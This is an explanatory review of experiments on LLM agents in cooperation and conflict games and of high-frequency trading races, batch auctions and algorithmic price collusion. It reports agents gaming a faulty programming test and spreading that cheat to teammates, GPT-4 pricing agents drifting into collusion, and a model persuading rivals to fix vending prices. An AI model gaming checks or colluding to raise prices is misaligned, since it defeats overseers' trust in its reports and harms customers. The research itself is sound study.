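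The ordinary models contributed more than the reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment with the same design (18.3). The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and drifted towards contributing nothing. Llama's agents used rewards almost exclusively, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

OpenAI's o3-mini complicates this picture, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran it at three levels of reasoning effort. Rewards only move tokens around, while each punishment destroys four. It is therefore possible to work out from the rules what each agent would have earned, on average, if nobody had punished anyone:

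| Model | Average contribution | Payoff per round without punishment | Actual payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

At higher reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed more and earned less. At high effort, the agents each lost over ten tokens per round to punishment, more than they gained from the shared pool. They would have been better off if they had all contributed nothing and not punished one another. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so the exact numbers could easily change. Within this one model, extra reasoning was associated with more willingness to contribute and to punish, not with free-riding.

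### Newer models and the effect of wording

By 2026 language models had mostly stopped cooperating in single games, and GPT-4o was the only model in Kundu and colleagues' experiment that still cooperated regularly without a similarity score. Nearly all the models' written reasoning was about maximising their own payoff, and very little was about what would be best for both players.

Wording and payoffs can change these results greatly. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, but wavered between cooperating and defecting in Kundu and colleagues' version. Three of the newer models began to cooperate when told that a similarity score was unavailable. In earlier work described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari presented the same games as dealings between diplomats or between casual friends. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the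 setting and showed little grasp of the game's structure, while GPT-4 and Llama 2 responded more to the structure.

Researchers can avoid the quirks of single moves by asking a model for a complete strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs. It did so under three kinds of prompt. One described the game directly, another disguised it as a real-life situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt.

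The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type. Types that earned more tended to replace those that earned less until only one type was left. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the cooperative type won most often.

This is weaker evidence of a cooperative bias than it sounds. In five of the ten cases, the cooperative type beat the neutral type by five percentage points or less. Neutral strategies cooperated almost as much, so once the aggressive type had died out, the other two earned nearly the same and chance largely decided which remained. The evidence that aggressive strategies did badly is clearer. They took over in 2% to 27% of simulations, although they started as a third of the population.

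The models also wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them, so the experiment measured how well such strategies did, not how often a model would choose one. Cooperative strategies in these matches retaliated. Those written by Claude cooperated with each other 99% of the time, but with aggressive opponents only 30% of the time. An aggressive strategy therefore averaged 1.9 points a round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative strategies would have earned 3.0 each. Entrants in Axelrod's first tournament had the same problem.

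After Claude was prompted to criticise and rewrite its strategies, the aggressive type took over in 23% of simulations instead of 2%, apparently largely because Claude had made its aggressive strategies cooperate more. The difference between how often its cooperative and aggressive strategies cooperated shrank from 56 percentage points to 16, and two aggressive strategies now averaged 2.4 points a round with each other instead of 1.0. Zúñiga Bolívar warns that such prompts could make populations of AI agents more hostile. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better example of this danger than Claude, because its rewritten aggressive strategies stayed aggressive and took over in 21% of simulations, up from 2%.

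When each move had a 10% chance of being accidentally reversed, the aggressive type took over more often for every model, in all 12 combinations. When aggressive agents also started with eight of the 12 places, they won between 52% and 77% of the time, compared with 67% by chance alone.

GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level of similarity in Kundu and colleagues' single prisoner's dilemma, but its strategies for the repeated game produced the most cooperative populations of the four models. A good reasoner that cares only about its own payoff would do the same in both cases. Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a study by Willis and colleagues in which newer models made outcomes worse when hundreds of agents copied successful strategies from one another.

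### When one attack ends the game

Reciprocity can't protect anyone if the first betrayal is also the last move. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, published a test of this kind in May 2026. Two agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome is to attack a peaceful opponent. Mutual peace comes next, then mutual attack, and the worst outcome is to do nothing while the other attacks. In the baseline version, agents don't know how many periods there will be. Chupilkin then added a third agent, announced that there would be exactly ten periods, or let the agents post messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how many ended in an attack, which Chupilkin calls war:

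| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the clearest effect. Claude never attacked in the baseline version, but all its games ended in war once it knew there were ten periods. Models often explained that attacking was the best move in the last period and reasoned backwards from there. Most of these wars began in the first period, so the models gave up nine periods of possible peace. People would probably have tried to cooperate for longer, as they do in the centipede game.

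Adding a third agent makes war more likely partly because one more agent could attack. If each of two GPT-5 Mini agents attacks half the time, a war breaks out in 75% of games. A third agent that is no more aggressive raises this to 87.5%. The same calculation for all four models predicts an overall rise from 65% to about 71%. The actual rate rose to 81.3%, and most of the difference comes from Claude, which went from no wars to six in 20 games.

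Adding messages seems to have reduced war before any agent had read one. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was posted, yet wars in the first period fell from 51 in the baseline version to 33 in the version with messages. Only one war began later in either version. What the agents said to each other can't explain this drop, so knowing that they would be able to talk, or just seeing communication mentioned in the prompt, must have made them less likely to attack.

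Chupilkin's baseline is also a hard test of cooperation because the prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether peace brings its benefit once or in every period. If the benefit repeats, a long peace may be worth more than one successful attack. If there is only one payoff, attacking at once is never worse than attacking later, and it rules out the worst outcome. GPT-5 used the single-payoff argument when it attacked, while Claude wrote about a stream of future benefits. Their war rates may therefore differ partly because they interpreted the prompt differently.

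Payne (2026) also found in *AI Arms and Influence* that deadlines change how models behave. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced its intended move and then chose its actual move, which could differ. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. GPT-5.2's overall win rate rose from zero without deadlines to 75% with them. No model ever gave in or withdrew, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. There were few games and each had to have a winner, so the results don't measure how willing the models were to cooperate. Notably, though, Claude did well in these crises even though a Claude model was the most peaceful in Chupilkin's game.

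Since behaviour changes so much from game to game, a single game is a poor measure of an agent's ability to cooperate. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in many settings and with many kinds of partner. They ran a contest in 2024 to test this ability. Entrants could change only the program around the language model, which handled things like memory and calculation, and not the model itself. The organisers tested the agents in situations the entrants hadn't seen, both as a minority among partners of a different type and as the majority. The agents of that time did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. The scores counted only the players' gains, so a good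 score could reflect cooperation that harms other people, as when sellers together keep prices high at their customers' expense.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also abandon restraint because they see others do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in November 2026 in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test of their code required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

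Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

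Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Models differed widely in how they responded to a single accepted cheat:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. It could recognise the problem, so lack of ability doesn't explain its restraint. Vaid suggests that differences in training might explain it.

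A teammate's cheat seems to spread both because it suggests that cheating is allowed and because it provides a working method. When agents read a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that permission matters, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw the rejected code still cheated.

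Warnings deterred cheating much more when they came before the system had accepted the cheat. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

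Cheating spread among these agents by imitation. They weren't rivals, and none of them lost anything when a teammate cheated, so there was no pressure to keep up and no arms race in the usual sense. If they had also been competing for a prize, each accepted cheat would have put honest agents at a disadvantage, and restraint would presumably have been even harder to maintain.

### Seven small models and a scarce resource

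Judging by its title, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) most directly answers whether cleverer agents do worse together. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points for electric cars, without knowing its capacity. If the number who try to use it is within capacity, those who tried gain a point and those who held back lose one. If too many try, the system overloads, and those who tried lose a point while those who held back gain one.

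Each agent used one of six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The model predicted how many agents would try in the next round, based on how many had tried in recent rounds. The agent then tended either to follow the prediction or to do the opposite. Johnson compared five versions of the population, which added different models, learning from results, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. "Intelligence" and "sophistication" refer here to these features, none of which makes an agent a better reasoner.

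The simplest population overloaded the system least when the resource had room for fewer than half the agents. With room for more than half, the populations that combined different models with learning did best, with almost no overload. Grouping helped when the resource was very scarce, because it kept agents from all moving together, but it did some harm when the resource was plentiful.

The comparison isn't a fair one, however. The simplest agents don't use a language model at all. Each flips a weighted coin, and Johnson sets the weight to the capacity divided by the number of agents. If there are two places for seven agents, each tries with a probability of 2/7. These agents therefore have the one piece of information that the others lack. To see how much this matters, compare them with seven agents who know nothing and flip a fair coin:

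| Places for seven agents | Overload with the right probability | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse with up to three places and better with four or more, so the result reverses at half the population even though no intelligence is involved. With one place, Johnson's most sophisticated agents overloaded the system 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% rate for agents flipping a fair coin. About three or four of them tended to try even when there was room for more. Agents that try about half the time, whatever the capacity, can therefore explain much of the finding. They try too often when places are scarce, but when places are plentiful they avoid overload by leaving some empty, a form of waste that Johnson's measure doesn't include.

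Johnson also reports that some agents benefited greatly from the collective failure. When the resource had one place, agents that followed their model's predictions won 84% of rounds. In an overloaded round, the agents that stay away win. Since the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, at least nine in ten of those wins must have come from holding back, so these agents were good at avoiding a crowd but got little use out of the resource.

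The experiment does show that learning can make a group do worse. When places were scarce, identical models that learned from their results had the most overload, because they tended to move together. This fits the earlier examples in which each agent responds sensibly to what has happened but the group does badly. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two chargers to install the same cheap software in every car. That software would need to be given the number of cars and chargers, and giving the more sophisticated agents the same information might help them just as much.

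A better test of ability would give weak and strong reasoners the same information and the same goal. Johnson mentions a related study with Dhwanil Mori in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same kind of game, and the larger, more capable models did worse. That comes closer to the claim in the title, but models of different sizes from different companies also differ in their training.

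## Markets: the cost of the race and who pays for cooperation

Most of these experiments rewarded their players with points, so we can't use them to measure what a race costs in money. Stock exchanges are more informative, because they time orders to within a millionth of a second and every trade has a price. They also have customers, so we can study how people outside the race are affected when rivals compete harder or stop competing.

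### One quote and ten firms

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, or spread, from investors who want to trade immediately. Most exchanges trade continuously, meaning they process messages one at a time in order of arrival.

Suppose a fund that tracks American shares is worth $100.00, and a market maker is offering 1,000 units of it at $100.01. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $100.06. Ten firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same moment. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, while the other nine send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, each is equally likely to get its message in first, so the market maker is too late nine times in ten. When that happens, the firm whose order arrives first pays $100,010 for units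 worth $100,060 and gains $50 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, or picking off a stale quote.

Each of the nine snipers expects to gain $5 from the jump, and the market maker expects to lose $45. No firm will post quotes unless that pays as well as sniping, so the market maker must earn $50 from investors for every such jump. The number of firms, N, makes no difference:

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,50+\frac{1}{N}\,50=50.$$

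Investors therefore pay the whole prize through a wider spread, although they took no part in the race. The firms spend their winnings on speed. If new firms keep joining until racing only breaks even, they spend the full $50 on cables, microwave links and engineers.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the rules of the exchange for the race to trade faster. They studied a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that follow the same index of American shares. A summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that the typical opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices shrank from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011. The profit from each opportunity stayed the same. Faster technology couldn't remove it, because the size of the gap depends on how far the news moves the price, and speed only decides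 which trader takes the profit.

### What the races in London were worth

Ordinary market data leaves out the losers of these races because a failed order doesn't change anything on the exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, also obtained the failed messages. Their data contains about 2.2 billion messages and covers 350 large companies on the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel orders at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

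The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have come within half a thousandth of a second of each other only three or four times a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, a message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange. Races in the average share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

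The average race was worth only about £2. Over a year, the races in Britain added up to about £60 million, which Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to about $5 billion for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. Investors pay around 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. That hardly matters to someone with a pension, but a large fund pays about £50,000 on every billion pounds it trades. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of immediate trading by 17%.

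These figures measure the prize, and firms could have spent much less than that to win it if few of them are able to compete. Six firms won 82% of the races. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, six equal rivals would together spend five-sixths of it, or roughly $4 billion a year here. That estimate is a guess from a simple model, applied to a worldwide total that was itself extrapolated from one exchange.

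The leading firms also gain at the expense of slower ones. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against existing quotes in races, but had posted only 42% of the quotes that others traded against.

### Experts hired as a deterrent

Firms can also compete by knowing more. *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) models firms that bargain directly with each other over assets that are hard to value. Suppose a bond is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110 to its owner, and is worth 10 more to a buyer with a client waiting for it. The buyer makes a single offer. If neither side knows which value is correct, the buyer offers 100, the owner accepts, and the buyer gains 10 on average.

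Now suppose the owner employs analysts who identify the value correctly 75% of the time. After a good report, the owner expects the bond to be worth 105 and would refuse 100. The buyer can offer 105, which the owner always accepts, or 95, which the owner accepts only after a bad report. Both offers earn the buyer 5 on average. In the model the buyer then chooses 105, so the owner gains 5 as well. The owner accepts 105 whatever the analysts report, so the analysts are valuable because they deter a low offer.

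Firms are sometimes buyers and sometimes owners. Each firm gains 10 in one role and nothing in the other if nobody employs analysts, and 5 in each role if everybody does. The average gain is 5 either way, but firms that employ analysts also have to pay their salaries. Whatever the others do, each firm does better by hiring analysts, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The harm is greater when markets become turbulent. Suppose the bond might now be worth 80 or 120. After a good report, the owner won't sell for less than 110, which is all the bond is worth to the buyer on average. The buyer offers 90 instead, and half the deals fail, though each would have created a gain of 10. Glode and colleagues show that firms will hire this many experts anyway if turbulence is rare enough. They suggest this helps explain why financial firms became so unwilling to trade with one another in the crisis that began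 in 2007.

This result is theoretical, and Glode and colleagues assume that expertise has no wider value, though they accept that real experts help people share risks and match buyers with sellers. *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) presents a later model that distinguishes bankers, who create gains that a firm can share with its trading partners, from traders, who help the firm take a larger share. Firms bid against one another for traders to keep them away from rivals, and traders earn more than bankers. High pay is therefore poor evidence that an expert adds much to the total gains.

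### What speed gives back

Defenders of fast trading argue that it makes prices more accurate and trading cheaper. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human dealers to computers brought clear improvements. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over millionths of a second.

More accurate prices can help people decide where to invest, but correcting them slightly sooner is of doubtful benefit, because no factory owner changes an investment plan over a price that was wrong for a tenth of a second. In a 2014 blog post, the economist John Cochrane accepts that fast traders make prices more efficient. He asks, though, whether society gains enough from having New York prices reflect Chicago prices a tenth of a second sooner to justify laying ever faster cables.

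Evidence is mixed on whether faster trading lowers trading costs. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, cite studies finding that spreads fell by 2% in Sweden after market makers got a better connection to the exchange, and by 10% in Japan after a faster system came in. In the United States, however, spreads fell by 2.6% when rain or snow disrupted some of the fast traders' strategies.

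These results can both be true if the effect of speed depends on who has it. In the example of the ten firms, a market maker slightly faster than everyone else would always cancel in time, and investors wouldn't have to cover its losses. If a sniper were slightly faster, the market maker would always cancel too late. An upgrade that everyone can buy helps both market makers and snipers, so it could help or hurt investors.

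### Taking away the prize for being first

A firm that stops investing in speed loses more races, so Budish, Cramton and Shim propose changing the rules for everyone with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then find one price at which supply meets demand.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer before the next auction. A sniper that was 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the news came in the last 10 millionths of a second, which happens one time in 10,000. Even if the market maker failed to cancel, several snipers would bid in the same auction. The highest bid wins, so they would compete on price rather than speed and push the price up from $100.01 towards $100.06. The market maker would then recover most of the $50.

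One objection is that traders wouldn't know until the auction ended whether their orders had gone through. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) adds that an exchange needs a way to divide shares among buyers who offer the same price, since it can no longer fill the earliest orders first. If it divides them in proportion to order size, a trader who wants 100 shares has a reason to ask for 1,000, so traders could compete by inflating their orders instead of by being fast.

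Taiwan provides the best test, although it went in the opposite direction. Its stock exchange held an auction about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about the result:

| After the switch to continuous trading | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Market used for comparison | South Korea | Hong Kong |
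| Market makers' losses to better-informed traders | Up 36.4% | No estimate |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices (weak evidence) | More than doubled across the five best prices |
| Trading volume | Up | Up 95%, compared with 80% in Hong Kong |

Citadel Securities is a market maker with a stake in continuous trading, but its data isn't necessarily wrong. The increase it found in shares on offer was mainly at prices further from the best one, so the two findings about supply can both be true. Its estimate of trading costs is weaker because it had no direct measure of the spread before the switch. It used short-term price movements instead, which also depend on news. Indriawan and colleagues estimated spreads from the orders left over after each auction, and matched each of 100 Taiwanese shares with a similar Korean one.

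Their results support Budish, Cramton and Shim on the main point, since continuous trading exposed market makers to more sniping. But the market makers' other costs and profits fell by 10.9%, which offset part of the increase. Among the least traded shares, the two effects cancelled out. Prices became more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others.

The switch also coincided with the start of the pandemic and the introduction of several new order types, which the Taiwan Stock Exchange lists in *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). Taiwan's five-second interval between auctions was also 50 times as long as the one Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the Taiwanese market improved between 2010 and 2014 as the exchange cut the interval from 25 seconds to 5. Auctions can therefore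 be too infrequent, and none of this evidence identifies the best interval.

A speed bump is a milder rule that delays incoming orders very briefly so that market makers can cancel first. Chen, Foley and colleagues studied one on a Canadian exchange in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017). Market makers there became more profitable, but trading became more expensive in the market as a whole, so protection on one exchange can shift losses to others.

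Exchanges have little reason to end the race themselves, because they earn more when people trade more, and races generate a lot of trades. Budish, Lee and Shim (2019), in *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, note that all 13 American stock exchanges used continuous trading at the time. By 2021 Cboe was the only American operator with permission to run batch auctions for shares, which it could do on one of its smaller exchanges alongside continuous trading. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* calls for careful experiments to find out why batch auctions haven't caught on and what academic research may be missing.

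### Programs that keep prices high

Batch auctions limit competition on speed but leave competition on price. Programs that set prices can learn to limit price competition too, so that customers pay more.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple reinforcement learning programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. Each program tried to maximise its own firm's profit and could see recent prices, but the programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. Two programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts, much as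 players of repeated games do.

They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be impractical in many real markets. The extra profit also fell from about 85% of the maximum with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four.

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms and maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, but prices soon rose above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models' written plans often included avoiding a price war. Competition law generally punishes agreements, so it is hard to apply to programs that never made one.

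Yao, Chen and Zhang's *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (April 2026) also reports that language models tend to cooperate, but some of its agents had much more help. The experiments mostly used Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their choices very slowly. For a bidding game, Yao and colleagues wrote a third prompt, which explained that everyone would gain if all bids fell, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agent to punish a rival who exploited it. Following such a plan is weak evidence that the agents would have thought of it themselves.

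The agents' behaviour still helps show how such a plan works. In a Cournot game, where players choose how much to produce and the total determines the price, two agents each began by producing 5 units. One dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75. When the researchers made one player jump to 5.625, the other retaliated with 5, then returned to 3.75 after its rival backed down. Near the end of the game, an agent began to cheat.

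Under Yao and colleagues' formula, these players are buyers. Each unit is worth 15 to them, and the price equals the total number of units they buy. At 5 units each, the price is 10 and each buyer nets 25. At 3.75 each, the price falls to 7.5 and each nets about 28. Yao and colleagues describe this as the social optimum, but they count only the players' gains. Suppose the price also equals what it costs the sellers to supply the last unit. The sellers' profit then falls by about 22, from 50 to about 28, while the buyers together gain about 6. The same arithmetic applies to two sellers who cut production to raise their price, except that their customers lose.

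In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest by Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines and can email one another. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its three competitors to fix prices, including $2.50 for standard items. Andon Labs had instructed it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year but hadn't mentioned price-fixing, so the cartel was the model's idea. This single episode doesn't show how often models would do the same, particularly if they were told to obey the law.

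### When restraint is good for everyone else

Whether restraint benefits outsiders depends on how the rivals' spending affected them. Yao and colleagues' bidding game is a smaller version of the contest for a prize of 100. Two agents compete for shares of a resource worth 2, and at the equilibrium each bids 0.5 and nets 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each nets 0.9, so together they save 0.8. The agents pay their bids to the operator of the resource, who loses exactly what they save. The saving would be a gain for society if the bids instead represented effort, such as hours spent outguessing each other.

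The effect on investors would depend on how the ten trading firms restrained themselves. If they agreed to stop buying faster equipment, one of them would still win $50 from each stale quote, and investors would still pay for it through the spread. Society would save the equipment and the engineers' time, but the firms would keep the money they used to spend on speed. If a batch auction removed the $50 prize, competition between market makers could pass the saving on to investors. If the firms instead agreed not to undercut one another's spreads, investors would pay more than they did during the race.

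Any of these arrangements could be stable, so stability alone is no reason to welcome one. The conditions that help rivals give up a wasteful race, especially being few, meeting often and seeing what the others do, also help them form a cartel. London's fastest traders met about once a minute in every large share, yet they went on racing. One possible reason is that public market data doesn't show who tried and failed, so a firm that held back couldn't easily check whether its rivals had done the same.

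In Yao and colleagues' study, groups of agents stopped cooperating when they could see only the total of everyone's choices, even though that was all they needed to calculate their profits. Hiding individual moves might protect customers from collusion between programs that set prices. But it would also make it harder for rivals to check that everyone is keeping an agreement to stop wasting money on speed, which is a reason to limit that race through the exchange's rules instead of a private agreement.
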